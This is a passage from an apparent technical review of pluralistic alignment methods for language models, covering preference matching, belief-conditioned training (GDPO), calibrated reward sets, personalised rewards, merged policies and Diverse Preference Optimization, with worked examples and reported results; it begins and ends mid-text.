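They measured success by sampling two answers to each test prompt and computing the KL divergence between the policy's split and the reward model's. The new term reduced the average divergence from 2.23 with ordinary training to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B at β = 1, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. A divergence of 1.57 is still a poor match. A policy would score that on a single pair if it always gave the answer that the reward model assigned a 21% chance. Llama's answers also more than doubled in length, and its measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the new term was meant to encourage variety.

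Matching the reward model perfectly wouldn't match people's opinions either. In the running example, preference matching produces A 43% of the time, C 32% and B 25%, the same as ordinary training at β = 1 with a reference model that gives all three answers equal probability. C is nobody's favourite, but it appears about a third of the time because its pooled reward is between those of A and B.

### Predicting a belief, then answering

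Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, start from the opinions themselves. Their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), divides the task of answering into two steps. The model first produces a belief b, meaning a degree of agreement with some position, and then writes an answer that expresses it:

p(y|x) = Σ_b p(b|x) · p(y|b,x)

In the running example, the beliefs would be "A is best", with probability 0.6, and "B is best", with probability 0.4. A model that always answered A after the first belief and B after the second would give the two answers in the right proportions.

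For each training question, the developer needs the share of the group that holds each belief, p*(b|x), and a written response for each belief. The shares can come from survey counts, or the developer can set them by hand for reasons of fairness. The loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the calibration loss,

KL(p(b|x), p*(b|x)) − log p(b|x)

Each belief has its own special token, and the KL part brings the probabilities of these tokens towards the group's shares. The other part trains the model to write the belief out in words. The second term in the sum is the DPO loss with the belief added to the prompt:

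−log σ( β log[p(y_c|x,b_c)/p_ref(y_c|x,b_c)] − β log[p(y_r|x,b_c)/p_ref(y_r|x,b_c)] )

Here y_c is a response that expresses the chosen belief b_c, and y_r is one that expresses some other belief.

In GDPO each vote is paired with the belief behind it, so conflicting votes no longer cancel. The model can learn that people with the first belief want A and people with the second want B. The DPO term still sharpens the policy, but only within each belief. The 60:40 split is represented by p(b|x), which the calibration loss fits directly to the share of people holding each belief.

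Yao and colleagues tested GDPO on questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey answers about global issues from people in different countries. They trained separate models for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. The opinion shares came from real people, but GPT-3.5 rephrased the questions and wrote a response for each survey answer. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance between each model's beliefs and the country's survey answers, which is zero for a perfect match. "Imitation" means ordinary fine-tuning on responses that already match the survey's opinion shares. DPO and GDPO also start with this step.

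| Model | Country | Imitation | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | United States | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| GPT-2 Large | Pakistan | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| GPT-2 Large | South Africa | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| Pythia-2.8B | United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| Pythia-2.8B | South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

Compared with imitation training alone, DPO made every model less representative of the population's opinions, and GDPO made every model more representative. During DPO training, the implicit reward for the least common opinions fell further and further below the reward for the responses they should have ranked above. GDPO raised the implicit reward for both common and rare opinions. When the researchers trained with each loss term alone, the calibration loss closed much of the gap, while the belief-conditioned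 DPO loss didn't help with calibration. On Pythia, most of GDPO's lead over DPO comes from DPO making the model less representative than imitation training alone did.

These distances describe only the belief token, not the answer that a user reads after it. GPT-4o judged whether each answer expressed the belief that the model had just produced. For Pythia and the United States, 58.2% of GDPO's answers did, compared with 46.9% of DPO's. Roughly four in ten of GDPO's answers therefore failed to express the stated belief, so the opinions in the answers may differ noticeably from the survey even though the model drew its beliefs in almost the right proportions. GPT-2 Large and Pythia were small models even in 2024, and a stronger model would probably follow its stated belief more reliably.

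The researchers repeated the test on real text, using Amazon users' reviews of 692 films. The model predicted a rating from one to five and then wrote a review to justify it. GDPO again came closest to the actual spread of ratings, and its reviews fitted their ratings best.

Survey answers and star ratings are convenient because they give people's beliefs directly. Most preference datasets don't, so Yao and colleagues suggest inferring beliefs with stance-detection software. Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A-IPO*, object that GDPO's performance depends heavily on grouping people accurately by belief. Surveys also limit the number of possible answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes a survey dataset with at most five options per question as much easier than questions from the game show Family Feud, where the model has to come up with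 both the answers and the share of people who give each one.

### A few rewards that vote

Pairwise calibration needs neither stated beliefs nor a record of who made which comparison. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward with a small set of rewards r₁, …, r_k and give them weights w₁, …, w_k that sum to one. Each reward votes for whichever answer it scores higher. The predicted share of people who prefer y to z is the total weight of the rewards that vote for y:

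p̂(y,z) = Σ_j w_j · 1[r_j(y) > r_j(z)]

The set is ε-calibrated if the squared difference between p̂ and the true share averages at most ε over prompts and pairs of answers drawn from the reference model.

In the running example, two rewards are enough to reproduce the votes exactly. One ranks the answers A, C, B and has a weight of 0.6. The other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 0.4. Together they predict a 60:40 split for A over B, for A over C and for C over B. The developer then trains one policy per reward. Choosing between the two policies at random, with the same weights, gives A about 60% of the time and B about 40% if β is small. Sharpening does no harm here, because each policy is meant to represent one consistent point of view.

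The rewards needn't correspond to actual groups of people. Halpern and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences change with context, and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, so fixed groups may be the wrong unit. Their main theorem shows that about 1/ε rewards are enough for a calibration error of ε, however large the population. To see why, suppose we draw k annotators at random and use each one's ranking as a reward with weight 1/k. If a share p of the population prefers y to z, the sample share has variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one sample must do as well as the average, so 25 rewards can keep the typical error to ten percentage points, and 100 can keep it to five.

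The theorem guarantees that a good small set exists, but developers don't have the annotators' full rankings to draw from. Halpern and colleagues (2025) also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even for one prompt with every vote share known. They therefore build the set greedily. They fit the first reward to the observed vote shares, fit the next to the remaining error, adjust all the weights, and repeat.

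They tested this on four datasets that have several labels for each pair. Three contain human votes, and the fourth uses scores from other models. On new prompts, two to four rewards trained from Llama-3-8B predicted the vote shares better than any single reward could by casting one all-or-nothing vote per pair. The comparison used a hypothetical single reward that always picked the majority's answer in the test data, which gave it an unfair advantage. The gains levelled off at about six rewards.

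The baseline was also weak because it could predict only 0% or 100%, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward gives probabilities in between. In the running example, the Bradley–Terry reward predicts 57% for A over C, 57% for C over B and 63% for A over B, all close to the true figure of 60%. Using several rewards should help mainly through the policies they produce, since a policy trained on the pooled reward will push those moderate probabilities towards 0% or 100%. Halpern and colleagues (2025) didn't train the policies, but they used each reward to rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed enough to represent distinct preferences.

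A calibrated set could still contain a reward that favours things nearly everyone rejects. To deal with this, they measure how often each reward disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator, and call it an outlier if that rate is well above some multiple, at least two, of the lowest rate any reward could achieve. They prove that dropping the outliers worsens calibration by only a limited amount. In the running example the second reward is safe, because it disagrees with people 60% of the time, which is less than twice the best possible reward's 40%. But if the population split 95:5 on every pair, the best reward would disagree 5% of the time and the minority's reward 95%. Because the rule doesn't distinguish dangerous views from rare ones, it could then discard the only reward that represented the minority.

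### First choices can't be read off the votes

Matching every pairwise vote doesn't guarantee matching people's first choices. Suppose a different group of ten people holds five rankings of A, B and C, with two people holding each: A–C–B, A–B–C, C–A–B, C–B–A and B–A–C. Six of them prefer A to B, six prefer A to C and six prefer C to B, as in the running example. But four like A best, four like C best and two like B best. The two rewards above are also perfectly calibrated for this population, yet their policies would almost never give C.

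Kim and colleagues conclude that no method based only on pooled pairwise votes can reproduce first choices exactly. Ideally, they would use random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite. Since the votes don't determine how many people rank each option first, they work out which shares are possible and choose a policy close to that range.

Some of the limits are easy to see. Everyone who likes A best also votes for A in every comparison, so A's share of first choices can't exceed its lowest vote, 60%. By the same reasoning, B and C can have at most 40% each. Kim and colleagues then ask for a weaker kind of proportionality, in which

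π(y) ≥ α · (share of people who like y best)

for every answer, with α as close to 1 as possible. One policy that does this here sets the probabilities in proportion to the three upper limits, which gives A about 43% of the time and B and C about 29% each. Each answer then gets at least 71% of its share, whichever population produced the votes. The price is that in the original population C appears 29% of the time with nobody who likes it best.

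They also limit what a group can gain by lying about its preferences. A group that makes up a share w of the population can't raise the probability of its favourite above γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and the two constants sum to one, so only the whole population can secure its favourite every time. Random dictatorship meets the strictest limit, γ₁ = 1. Single-reward training without a KL penalty doesn't guarantee any such limit.

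Kim and colleagues' method has a setting that gradually moves the policy away from proportionality and towards the Condorcet winner, the answer that a majority prefers to each alternative. In the running example, this would move the policy towards always giving A.

### Nash learning mixes answers for another reason

Nash learning from human feedback also produces a distribution over answers, and it is easy to mistake for a proportional method. Its aim is a policy that no rival can outvote, and Halpern and colleagues (2026) describe how developers approach this in practice by self-play, training the policy against answers from its own earlier versions. For one prompt and no KL penalty, the result is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. Write the majority margin as

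M(y,z) = P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y)

A distribution p is a maximal lottery if the average margin of y over z is at least zero when y is drawn from p and z from any other distribution q.

In the running example, A has a margin of 0.2 over both B and C. A policy that ever gave B or C would lose, on average, to one that always gave A. The maximal lottery therefore always gives A, and the four people who prefer another answer never get it. A 51:49 vote would have the same result. Nash learning loses less welfare than single-reward training in the worst case, but it doesn't give minorities a share of the answers.

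Mixing starts only when no answer beats all the others, which, apart from ties, means that the majorities run in a cycle. Suppose 45% of people rank three answers A–B–C, 35% rank them B–C–A and 20% rank them C–A–B. A beats B by 65:35, B beats C by 80:20, and C beats A by 55:45. Any single answer now loses to another one. The maximal lottery gives each answer a probability in proportion to the margin between the other two:

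| Answer | People who like it best | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 60% |
| B | 35% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 30% |

C gets three times as much probability as B, although fewer people like it best, because it beats A, the answer a rival would most often use against this policy. The probabilities therefore reflect how the majorities are deadlocked and reveal little about how opinion is spread. One advantage of maximal lotteries is that exact duplicates of an answer don't affect them, though near-duplicates can.

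### When shares are the wrong target

Proportionality is wrong for questions of fact, because the model would repeat a misconception in proportion to how many people believe it. Xiao and colleagues agree and want preference matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinion. Someone then has to sort the prompts, because a split vote looks the same whether people disagree about a fact or an opinion. Many questions also mix fact and opinion. For example, whether a government has handled climate change well depends partly on emissions figures and partly on what one thinks a government owes to future generations.

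Halpern and colleagues (2025) also rule out proportional sampling for some questions of opinion. They say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than an answer drawn from the population when an issue is highly contested or sensitive, though neutral wording can carry its own bias. For a general-purpose assistant, this would exclude much of the political material in GlobalOpinionQA. They think proportional sampling is most useful where variety is welcome, as in recommendations and creative work such as writing stories or generating images.

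A developer also has to specify whose shares of opinion the model should match. Wu and Bodhwani give an example of two equally large groups, one of which chooses A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' shares still matches the overall 50:50 split but is wrong about both groups. Smaller groups have fewer survey responses to check the model against.

A model that matches the range of opinion still gives each user only one answer from that range, which is an objection even on pure matters of taste. Yao and colleagues asked their models about the European Union's response to climate change. In the survey, 56% of respondents thought the EU was doing a somewhat good job and 8% a very bad one. The GDPO model happened to give the 8% view and wrote that the EU's climate policies had been a complete failure. Over thousands of conversations that answer may come up in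 the right proportion, but a person who asks once sees only a confident opinion, with no sign of how rare it is.

The lottery is also a poor way to give people an opinion they share. If users' views are distributed like those of the survey respondents, drawing answers in proportion matches a user's own view about 38% of the time, while always giving the most common view matches it 56% of the time. In the running example, the figures are 52% and 60%. A better defence of the lottery is its effect on users as a whole. If a model gives millions of people only the majority's view, other views may become harder to find, whereas a lottery keeps them in circulation.

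Often the model could simply report what share of people hold each view. *WARP* (2026), which deals with summaries of a community's opinions, instructs an automatic judge that a good answer gives readers a correct sense of how common each view is, and that giving a 10% minority the same weight as a 70% majority is misleading. Models may also be better at reporting these shares than at matching them in their own answers. According to earlier work cited in *Speak vs. Know* (2026), the percentages models state when asked to describe a population's opinions are closer to survey results than their own answer probabilities, which are concentrated on one or two options.

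A developer with a set of calibrated rewards doesn't have to choose among the resulting policies at random either. Halpern and colleagues (2025) suggest that the system could show one answer from each policy side by side, or use the policy that fits a preference the user has stated.

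## Learning a separate reward for each person or group

A system that can identify who is asking can give each person the answer they prefer. In the running example, it can give A to each of the six and B to each of the four, so each of the ten gets an answer worth 1 to them. As with the calibrated reward sets in the previous section, sharpening then does no harm.

One person usually provides too few comparisons to fit a reward to their preferences. The methods below therefore learn mostly from everyone's data, and estimate or choose only a few numbers for each user.

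### Inferring a hidden variable from a few choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, represent the differences between users with a hidden variable z, a list of numbers. Their reward model takes z as an extra input, much as Bakker and colleagues' model took a written opinion. A second network, the encoder, estimates z from comparisons c that the user has already made. It outputs a probability distribution q(z|c), which can be wide when the comparisons leave z uncertain.

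Ideally, training would maximise the probability of each user's choices, averaged over every value of z under a prior distribution p(z). That average is intractable, but Jensen's inequality shows that its logarithm is never lower than

E[ log σ( r(x,y_w,z) − r(x,y_l,z) ) ] − KL( q(z|c) ‖ p(z) )

where E is the average over z drawn from q(z|c). Poddar and colleagues maximise this lower bound over all users and comparisons. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry fit, now with a reward that depends on the user. The second term keeps the estimate of z close to the prior unless the user's choices give a reason to move it.

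In the running example, a single comparison can be enough to change which answer is best for a user. Let p be the probability that a user is one of the four who prefer B. On average, B is then worth p to that user, A is worth 1 − p, and C is worth 0.7 − 0.1p. C is the best choice while p is between about 0.33 and 0.64, so a new user, for whom p is 0.4, should get C, the compromise. Suppose the user then compares A with B, and people pick their real favourite 80% of the time. Choosing B raises p to 0.73, which makes B the best answer, and choosing A lowers p to 0.14, which makes A the best.

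Poddar and colleagues' procedure draws one value of z and uses only that value. If z represented which of the two camps a user belonged to, a user with no recorded choices would get A 60% of the time, B 40% of the time and never the compromise, C. Averaging the reward over z before choosing an answer would keep C available.

A question that both camps would answer the same way doesn't help identify a user's camp. The developer can use the encoder's uncertainty to pick the questions expected to give the most information about z. In simulated control tasks, this reached the same performance with half as many questions.

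The main language experiment used two simulated users. One always preferred the answer scored higher for helpfulness, and the other preferred the answer scored higher for honesty. The researchers removed pairs on which the two agreed. With Llama-2-7B, the personalised reward model predicted 76.4% of choices and an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward predicted 47.2%. The baseline was bound to do badly, since one reward can't match two users who disagree on every pair. The useful finding is that a handful of choices was enough to distinguish the users. With four simulated users and the smaller GPT-2, the gap was narrower, at 61.5% against 53.5%. These tests measured the accuracy of the reward, not the quality of answers from a policy trained on it.

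A new user answers two to eight questions from a fixed list and doesn't have to give personal details such as age or nationality. The method can still work when some answers are careless. It beat the baselines when a quarter of a user's answers were flipped at random, and only matched the ordinary reward when half were flipped, which leaves no information in the answers.

### Mixing a few shared rewards

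Grouping annotators by expectation–maximisation puts each person in one cluster. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, let people fall in between. They borrow the ideal-point model from psychology, in which each person has a favourite spot in some space of answers and prefers whichever answer lies closer to it. User i's ideal point is a weighted average of K shared prototypes,

a_i = w_i1·p₁ + … + w_iK·p_K

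with weights that are never negative and sum to one. The chance that this user prefers y₁ to y₂ is

h( ‖f(x,y₂) − f(a_i)‖² − ‖f(x,y₁) − f(a_i)‖² )

where f is a learned map into a space in which distance matches people's judgements, and h is an increasing function equal to one half at zero.

In the running example, A, C and B could sit on a line at 0, 0.5 and 1, with a prototype at each end. Placing the six people at 0 and the four at 1 gives both groups the right rankings. A newcomer with equal weights sits in the middle and likes C best, although none of the original ten did. To place a newcomer, the developer freezes f and the prototypes and fits only the K weights to that person's comparisons, so using more prototypes means asking each newcomer more questions.

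Several later methods mix rewards directly. In *LoRe* (2025), user u's reward is

r_u(x,y) = w_u1·r₁(x,y) + … + w_uK·r_K(x,y)

and a new user again supplies just enough comparisons to fit the weights. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies the idea to the reward model's parameters, so that each user's adjustment is a shared matrix multiplied by an individual one. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains the starting values of the weights, so that a small amount of fitting suits them to any particular user.

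Allowing negative weights can reduce the number of shared rewards needed. One reward that scores A, C and B at 1, 0 and −1 describes all ten annotators if the six give it a weight of 1 and the four give it a weight of −1. LoRe, which doesn't allow negative weights, needs two rewards for the same population. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 60 simulated people with preset preferences. With one shared reward, LoRe predicted 50.9% of choices correctly, while a version that allowed negative weights predicted 89.0%. With two shared rewards, LoRe predicted 88.8%.

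The clearest gain in Chen and colleagues (2024) also comes from constructed preferences. They took pairs of generated images that people had compared and added colour filters that two invented groups of users liked differently. At the strongest setting, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a single reward. On summaries rated by real annotators, though, accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. They suggest that the project that collected the ratings had already removed most of the disagreement by giving annotators strict criteria and keeping only those who agreed with the researchers often enough.

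That explanation is plausible for the summaries but may be incomplete. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from individual weights on PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets that record who made each choice and were built to preserve disagreement. LoRe's published accuracies are higher than those in their replication, but correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated that a bug in the released data preparation had affected the published figures. Shared-reward methods can clearly recover individual preferences that are strong and fit the model's form, but it is much less clear that ordinary users' comparisons contain enough such preferences.

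### Merging and steering policies

A user could also just state a preference. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, train one policy per preference and average their parameters when a request arrives:

θ = w₁·θ₁ + w₂·θ₂ + … + w_n·θ_n

The weights sum to one and reflect what the user has asked for. MPO, described earlier, multiplies the policies' probabilities, which gives the exact optimum for a weighted sum of rewards. Averaging parameters isn't guaranteed to reach that optimum, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters. But it produces a single model that is no slower to run than any of the originals.

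Jang and colleagues used six preferences in three opposed pairs: answers for a schoolchild or for a doctoral student, concise or full answers, and a friendly or unfriendly manner. Choosing one from each pair gives eight kinds of simulated user. GPT-4 labelled the training data for the language model Tulu-7B. GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers then judged which answers to 50 prompts better met each simulated user's stated preferences. The table shows each method's average win rate against the other five, excluding ties.

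| Method | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Tulu-7B | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary single-reward RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Stating the preferences in the prompt | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Imitating answers that fit the preferences | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on all eight combinations | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Merged policies | 55.2% | 55.3% |

GPT-4 and the crowdworkers each preferred the merged policies to ordinary RLHF in 55% of direct comparisons, a modest lead over a model that never learned what the user wanted. Prompting is the fairer baseline, and the merged policies beat it in 55.0% of comparisons according to GPT-4 and 62.5% according to the crowdworkers. The judges disagreed about which method was best overall. The stronger argument for merging is that it requires less training. With ten pairs of opposed preferences, a developer would train 20 policies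 and could serve all 1,024 combinations. When the researchers added two new styles, they trained only two more policies, while the rival method had to be retrained from scratch on sixteen combinations.

Not every quality needs a setting of its own. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, look for ways to tell in advance, using an extension of DPO called MODPO. Suppose the developer wants the best policy for w·r₁ + (1 − w)·r₂, where r₁ is helpfulness and r₂ some other quality. By the rearrangement behind DPO, the difference in helpfulness between the winner and loser of a pair is

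r₁(y_w) − r₁(y_l) = (1/w) · [ β·d − (1 − w)·m ]

Here d is the difference between the two answers' values of log(π/π_ref), and m is the difference between their scores on r₂. Putting the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss for training on comparisons of helpfulness. At w = 1 it is ordinary DPO, and each lower value of w produces a policy that gives more weight to the second quality.

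Before training, Tsoi and Dönmez measured the conflict rate, which is how often the two qualities favour different answers in a pair, and the correlation between the two scores across the reference model's own answers. On HelpSteer, a dataset scored by human annotators, helpfulness and correctness conflicted in 2.7% of pairs and had a correlation of 0.98. Training improved both at every value of w, so offering users a choice between them would be pointless. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77.4% of pairs, and every gain in one reduced the other.

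The forecast failed on UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4. The measurements suggested that helpfulness and truthfulness were compatible, yet every trained model scored worse on truthfulness than the reference model. Many answers had become very long and repetitive. When the researchers discouraged repetition during generation, both scores rose, so the apparent conflict between the two values came at least partly from a fault in how the models generated text.

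They also tested merging on the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. To approximate a model trained at a new setting of that balance, they averaged the two models trained at the settings on either side. On the automatic judges' scales, the mean gap from a model trained directly at the new setting was 1.14 for the merged model and 1.69 for the nearest existing model. Half of the comparisons between merged and directly trained models still showed a detectable difference. The experiments used automatic scores and no users, and each model was trained only once.

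### When everyone has to get the same answer

A public notice or an official summary has to be the same for every reader. Separate rewards still help, because the developer can see how each option would affect different people. If the learned rewards matched the true utilities, weighting each camp's reward by the camp's size would lead to C, whereas the pooled reward led to A.

That depends on the rewards sharing a common scale, which comparisons don't provide. Poddar and colleagues had this problem when training one policy for many values of z. They replaced each reward with the predicted probability that an option beats a random alternative, which is the user's own Borda score. This puts everyone's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, but if choices are free of error, it discards how strongly people feel, so A wins again.

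The developer also has to decide how much weight to give each reward. Wu and Bodhwani warn that weighting components equally makes the result depend on how someone happened to divide them. With one reward per camp and equal weights, C scores 0.65, while A and B each score 0.50. If the learning procedure splits the reward for the camp of four into two identical copies, the scores become 0.33 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.63 for C. The public answer then changes from C to B, even though everyone's preferences are the same as before.

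Personal rewards supply better information for a collective decision, but they don't determine who should give way when people disagree. Merged policies and written principles don't settle this either. Someone must fix the weights of a merged policy before publishing anything. Halpern and colleagues (2026) point out that the "constitution" in Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model against a list of principles, is itself the product of aggregating people's views, and that someone must still resolve conflicts between the principles.

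### Objections to giving people what they prefer

Critics worry that personalisation will narrow what people see. In the running example, nobody would ever see C or the other camp's favourite. The narrowing could also reinforce itself. Wu and Bodhwani note that people can't choose a viewpoint that never appears among the candidates, so later comparisons from a personalised system would tend to confirm the profile it started with. Occasional exceptions would reduce utility only slightly. If the four people received C in one of every ten answers, their mean utility would fall from 1 to 0.96. A developer could also limit personalisation to style, although even a preference for brevity removes background a reader might need. None of the experiments above followed real users over time, so they provide no estimate of how much narrowing occurs or how well these limits would work.

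Flattery is a more serious problem, because it can make personal rewards worse than a pooled one. Suppose 20% of users believe a misconception and choose answers that repeat it. A pooled reward favours the correct answer, which the other 80% prefer, but a personal reward that fits the 20% well trains the model to repeat the misconception to them. The obvious remedy is Kazeev and Phan's fixed minimum standard of accuracy and honesty. The developer has to enforce it separately, because a user's comparisons don't distinguish a preference for plain language from a preference for being agreed with.

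There is some evidence that tailoring can make answers less helpful in general or less harmless. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which answers were generally more helpful, ordinary RLHF came first, although the merged policies did about as well as the original model. Tsoi and Dönmez found that, on prompts that included attempts to provoke harmful output, answers became less harmless as the setting moved towards helpfulness. A developer could limit the setting's range, but Tsoi and Dönmez regard the choice of which trade-offs to offer as a governance question that their experiments can't answer.

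Group labels raise the risk of stereotyping. If 60% of some group prefer A, giving A to every member is wrong for the other 40%. A label can also push a model too far in the right direction. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring

Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_g, P_H)

where P_H is the spread of answers that people in the group really give, P₀ and P_g are the model's answers without and with the label, and D is a distance between distributions. Suppose the group splits 60:40, the unlabelled model 50:50 and the labelled model 95:5. By total variation distance, Δ is 0.10 − 0.35 = −0.25, so the label has made the model less accurate about the group. They also recommend including questions on which groups barely differ, because a model that invents a difference there is producing a stereotype. Inferring preferences from a user's own choices avoids the label, but developers can bring the problem back by naming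 a cluster after a social group without checking with its members.

People can reveal private information by choosing between answers, even if they never fill in a form. Poddar and colleagues' encoder placed their two types of simulated user in visibly separate clusters, and the personalisation depended on that separation. If the types had been political or religious, anyone who obtained a user's z could have inferred that person's affiliation. Declared preferences give people more control, and Jang and colleagues count letting users decide which personal information to reveal as an advantage of their approach. With a shared-reward method, a developer could keep each user's few weights on the user's own device and let the user delete them. Deletion would return that person to the average reward, but if their comparisons had helped to train the shared components, it wouldn't remove what those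 components had learned from them.

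## Keeping one reward but varying the answers: Diverse Preference Optimization

Personal rewards help when people want different things, but a model can give repetitive answers even when nobody disagrees. When Lanchantin and colleagues repeatedly asked Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a character, it named the character Astrid more than 10% of the time. Few people would object to that name or to most of the alternatives, so a better way of combining preferences wouldn't make the characters more varied.

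Lanchantin and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the optimisation. If a thousand answers share the highest reward, a policy that always gives one of them has the same expected reward as a policy that uses them all. The KL penalty keeps answers with equal rewards in the ratio they had in the reference model, but when β is low, small differences in reward still become large differences in probability.

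Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) is meant to train a policy that makes good answers more likely than bad ones and gives all the good answers similar probabilities. It keeps the single reward and works toward both goals through the choice of training pairs.

### From a pool of answers to one training pair

For each prompt, the developer samples N answers from the model, and a reward model gives each one a score s. In the version of DPO that serves as the comparison, the highest-scoring answer becomes the winner of the training pair and the lowest-scoring one becomes the loser. DivPO considers more candidates at both ends. If s_max and s_min are the highest and lowest scores in the pool, the candidates are

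possible winners: s ≥ s_max − ρ(s_max − s_min)

possible losers: s ≤ s_min + ρ(s_max − s_min)

The developer sets ρ between 0 and 0.5. At ρ = 0 the pair is the same as in DPO, and at ρ = 0.5 every answer is either a possible winner or a possible loser. The developer takes the most unusual answer from the possible winners and the most ordinary one from the possible losers, then trains the policy on this pair with the standard DPO loss.

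Suppose six stories score 10, 9, 8, 4, 3 and 2. DPO trains the model to prefer the 10 to the 2. In Diverse Preference Optimization, ρ = 0.3 gives a margin of 2.4 points, so the winner can be any of the top three stories and the loser any of the bottom three. If the model rarely writes the story that scored 8 and often writes the one that scored 4, it is trained to prefer the 8 to the 4. A common story that scored 10 can't be the loser, but training doesn't directly encourage it either.

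DivPO needs some measure of how unusual an answer is, and Lanchantin and colleagues try three. One is the model's own probability:

D(y) = −log π(y|x)

"Diverse Preference Optimization" tests three ways of measuring how diverse an answer is. The first counts an answer as diverse if the model is unlikely to repeat it. The second uses word frequency and treats an answer as ordinary if its words appear often in the other candidate answers. In the third, a larger language model reads the candidates and picks the most and least unusual.

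### Personas, keywords and stories

All the experiments start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the first, the model had to produce a character with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed data format. The reward was 1 for correct formatting and 0 otherwise, so every valid character had the same reward and the threshold ρ played no part. The researchers trained the model to prefer unusual valid characters to common ones, and added pairs of valid and invalid outputs so that it would keep to the format. They then sampled 10,000 characters and divided the number of different names, cities and occupations by the number of valid outputs.

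In online training, which uses fresh samples from the current model at every step, DivPO averaged 54.14% on this measure and DPO averaged 8.54%. The paper's abstract describes this as "45.6% more diverse", but 45.6 is the difference in percentage points, and DivPO's figure was more than six times DPO's. When all the training pairs came from the starting model, the best DivPO version scored 45.73% and DPO scored 20.44%. Nearly all the outputs were valid in both cases, and a separate reward model, ArmoRM, gave them similar quality scores.

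The DPO result is surprising because the formula for the best policy predicts no narrowing here. All valid characters had equal rewards, so they should have kept their original proportions. Yet the starting model produced about 1,390 different first names in some 4,550 valid outputs, while online DPO produced only about 1,160 in nearly 10,000. The training process must have caused that narrowing, probably because, as Lanchantin and colleagues suggest, a model training on its own output has less variety to learn from as its answers narrow. Online DivPO counteracts this because a name that becomes common also becomes a likely loser.

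The researchers trained and tested the model on the same single prompt, so the result doesn't show that the variety carries over to other requests.

The second experiment used 6,000 invented story titles, 5,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. For each title, the model listed five words that the story might contain. ArmoRM chose the training pairs and also judged the results. DivPO used the probability measure. The table shows the number of different words across 16 lists per title, ArmoRM's average score, and how often ArmoRM preferred the model's list to the starting model's.

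| Model | Different words | Average score | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.8 | 0.1178 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.1759 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 0.1716 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 44.4 | 0.1645 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 0.1645 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 40% | 64.6 | 0.1579 | 53.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 0.1446 | 39.7% |

The abstract's "74.6% increase in story diversity" compares DPO with DivPO at ρ = 30%, and it refers to these lists of keywords, not to stories. The average score is only 6.4% lower, but the win rate falls from 83.5% to 67.7%, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim of similar win rates. At ρ = 10%, DivPO avoids this drop, and the gain in different words is about 10%.

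The average scores may also overstate how good every trained model is. ArmoRM doesn't penalise lists with the wrong number of words, so the researchers set the score of such lists to zero. This probably explains how DivPO at ρ = 50% can have a higher average than the starting model and still lose most comparisons with it. Part of the improvement over the starting model would then come from learning to write lists of exactly five words.

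For the title "The Eyes of the World", DPO's 16 lists contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared in 11 of the lists. DivPO's lists contained 58 different words and had the same average score. Their most common word, "omniscient", appeared in only five lists.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested whole stories by giving each list of keywords to the original Llama model and having it write a paragraph. At ρ = 30%, the stories from DivPO's keywords contained about 15% more different words than those from DPO's, a much smaller gain than for the keywords alone. Most of the words in a story come from the model that writes it, and that model had no diversity training. Some of the extra words are also of doubtful value. One published DivPO story mentions "luminesce interventions", and another a creature called the "Chimarera". ArmoRM gave the 16 stories in that set an average score of 0.1750,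 against 0.1800 for DPO's, but no human readers rated the stories.

### Ordinary requests

A later version of the paper, from May 2025, adds a test on general instructions. The researchers trained the model on 10,000 real requests from ChatGPT users. They then measured variety across 32 answers to each test prompt and had GPT-4 compare one answer per prompt with GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Model | Different words | Win rate, adjusted for length | Average length |
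|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,393 | 23.6% | 2,643 |
| DPO | 995 | 41.3% | 1,915 |
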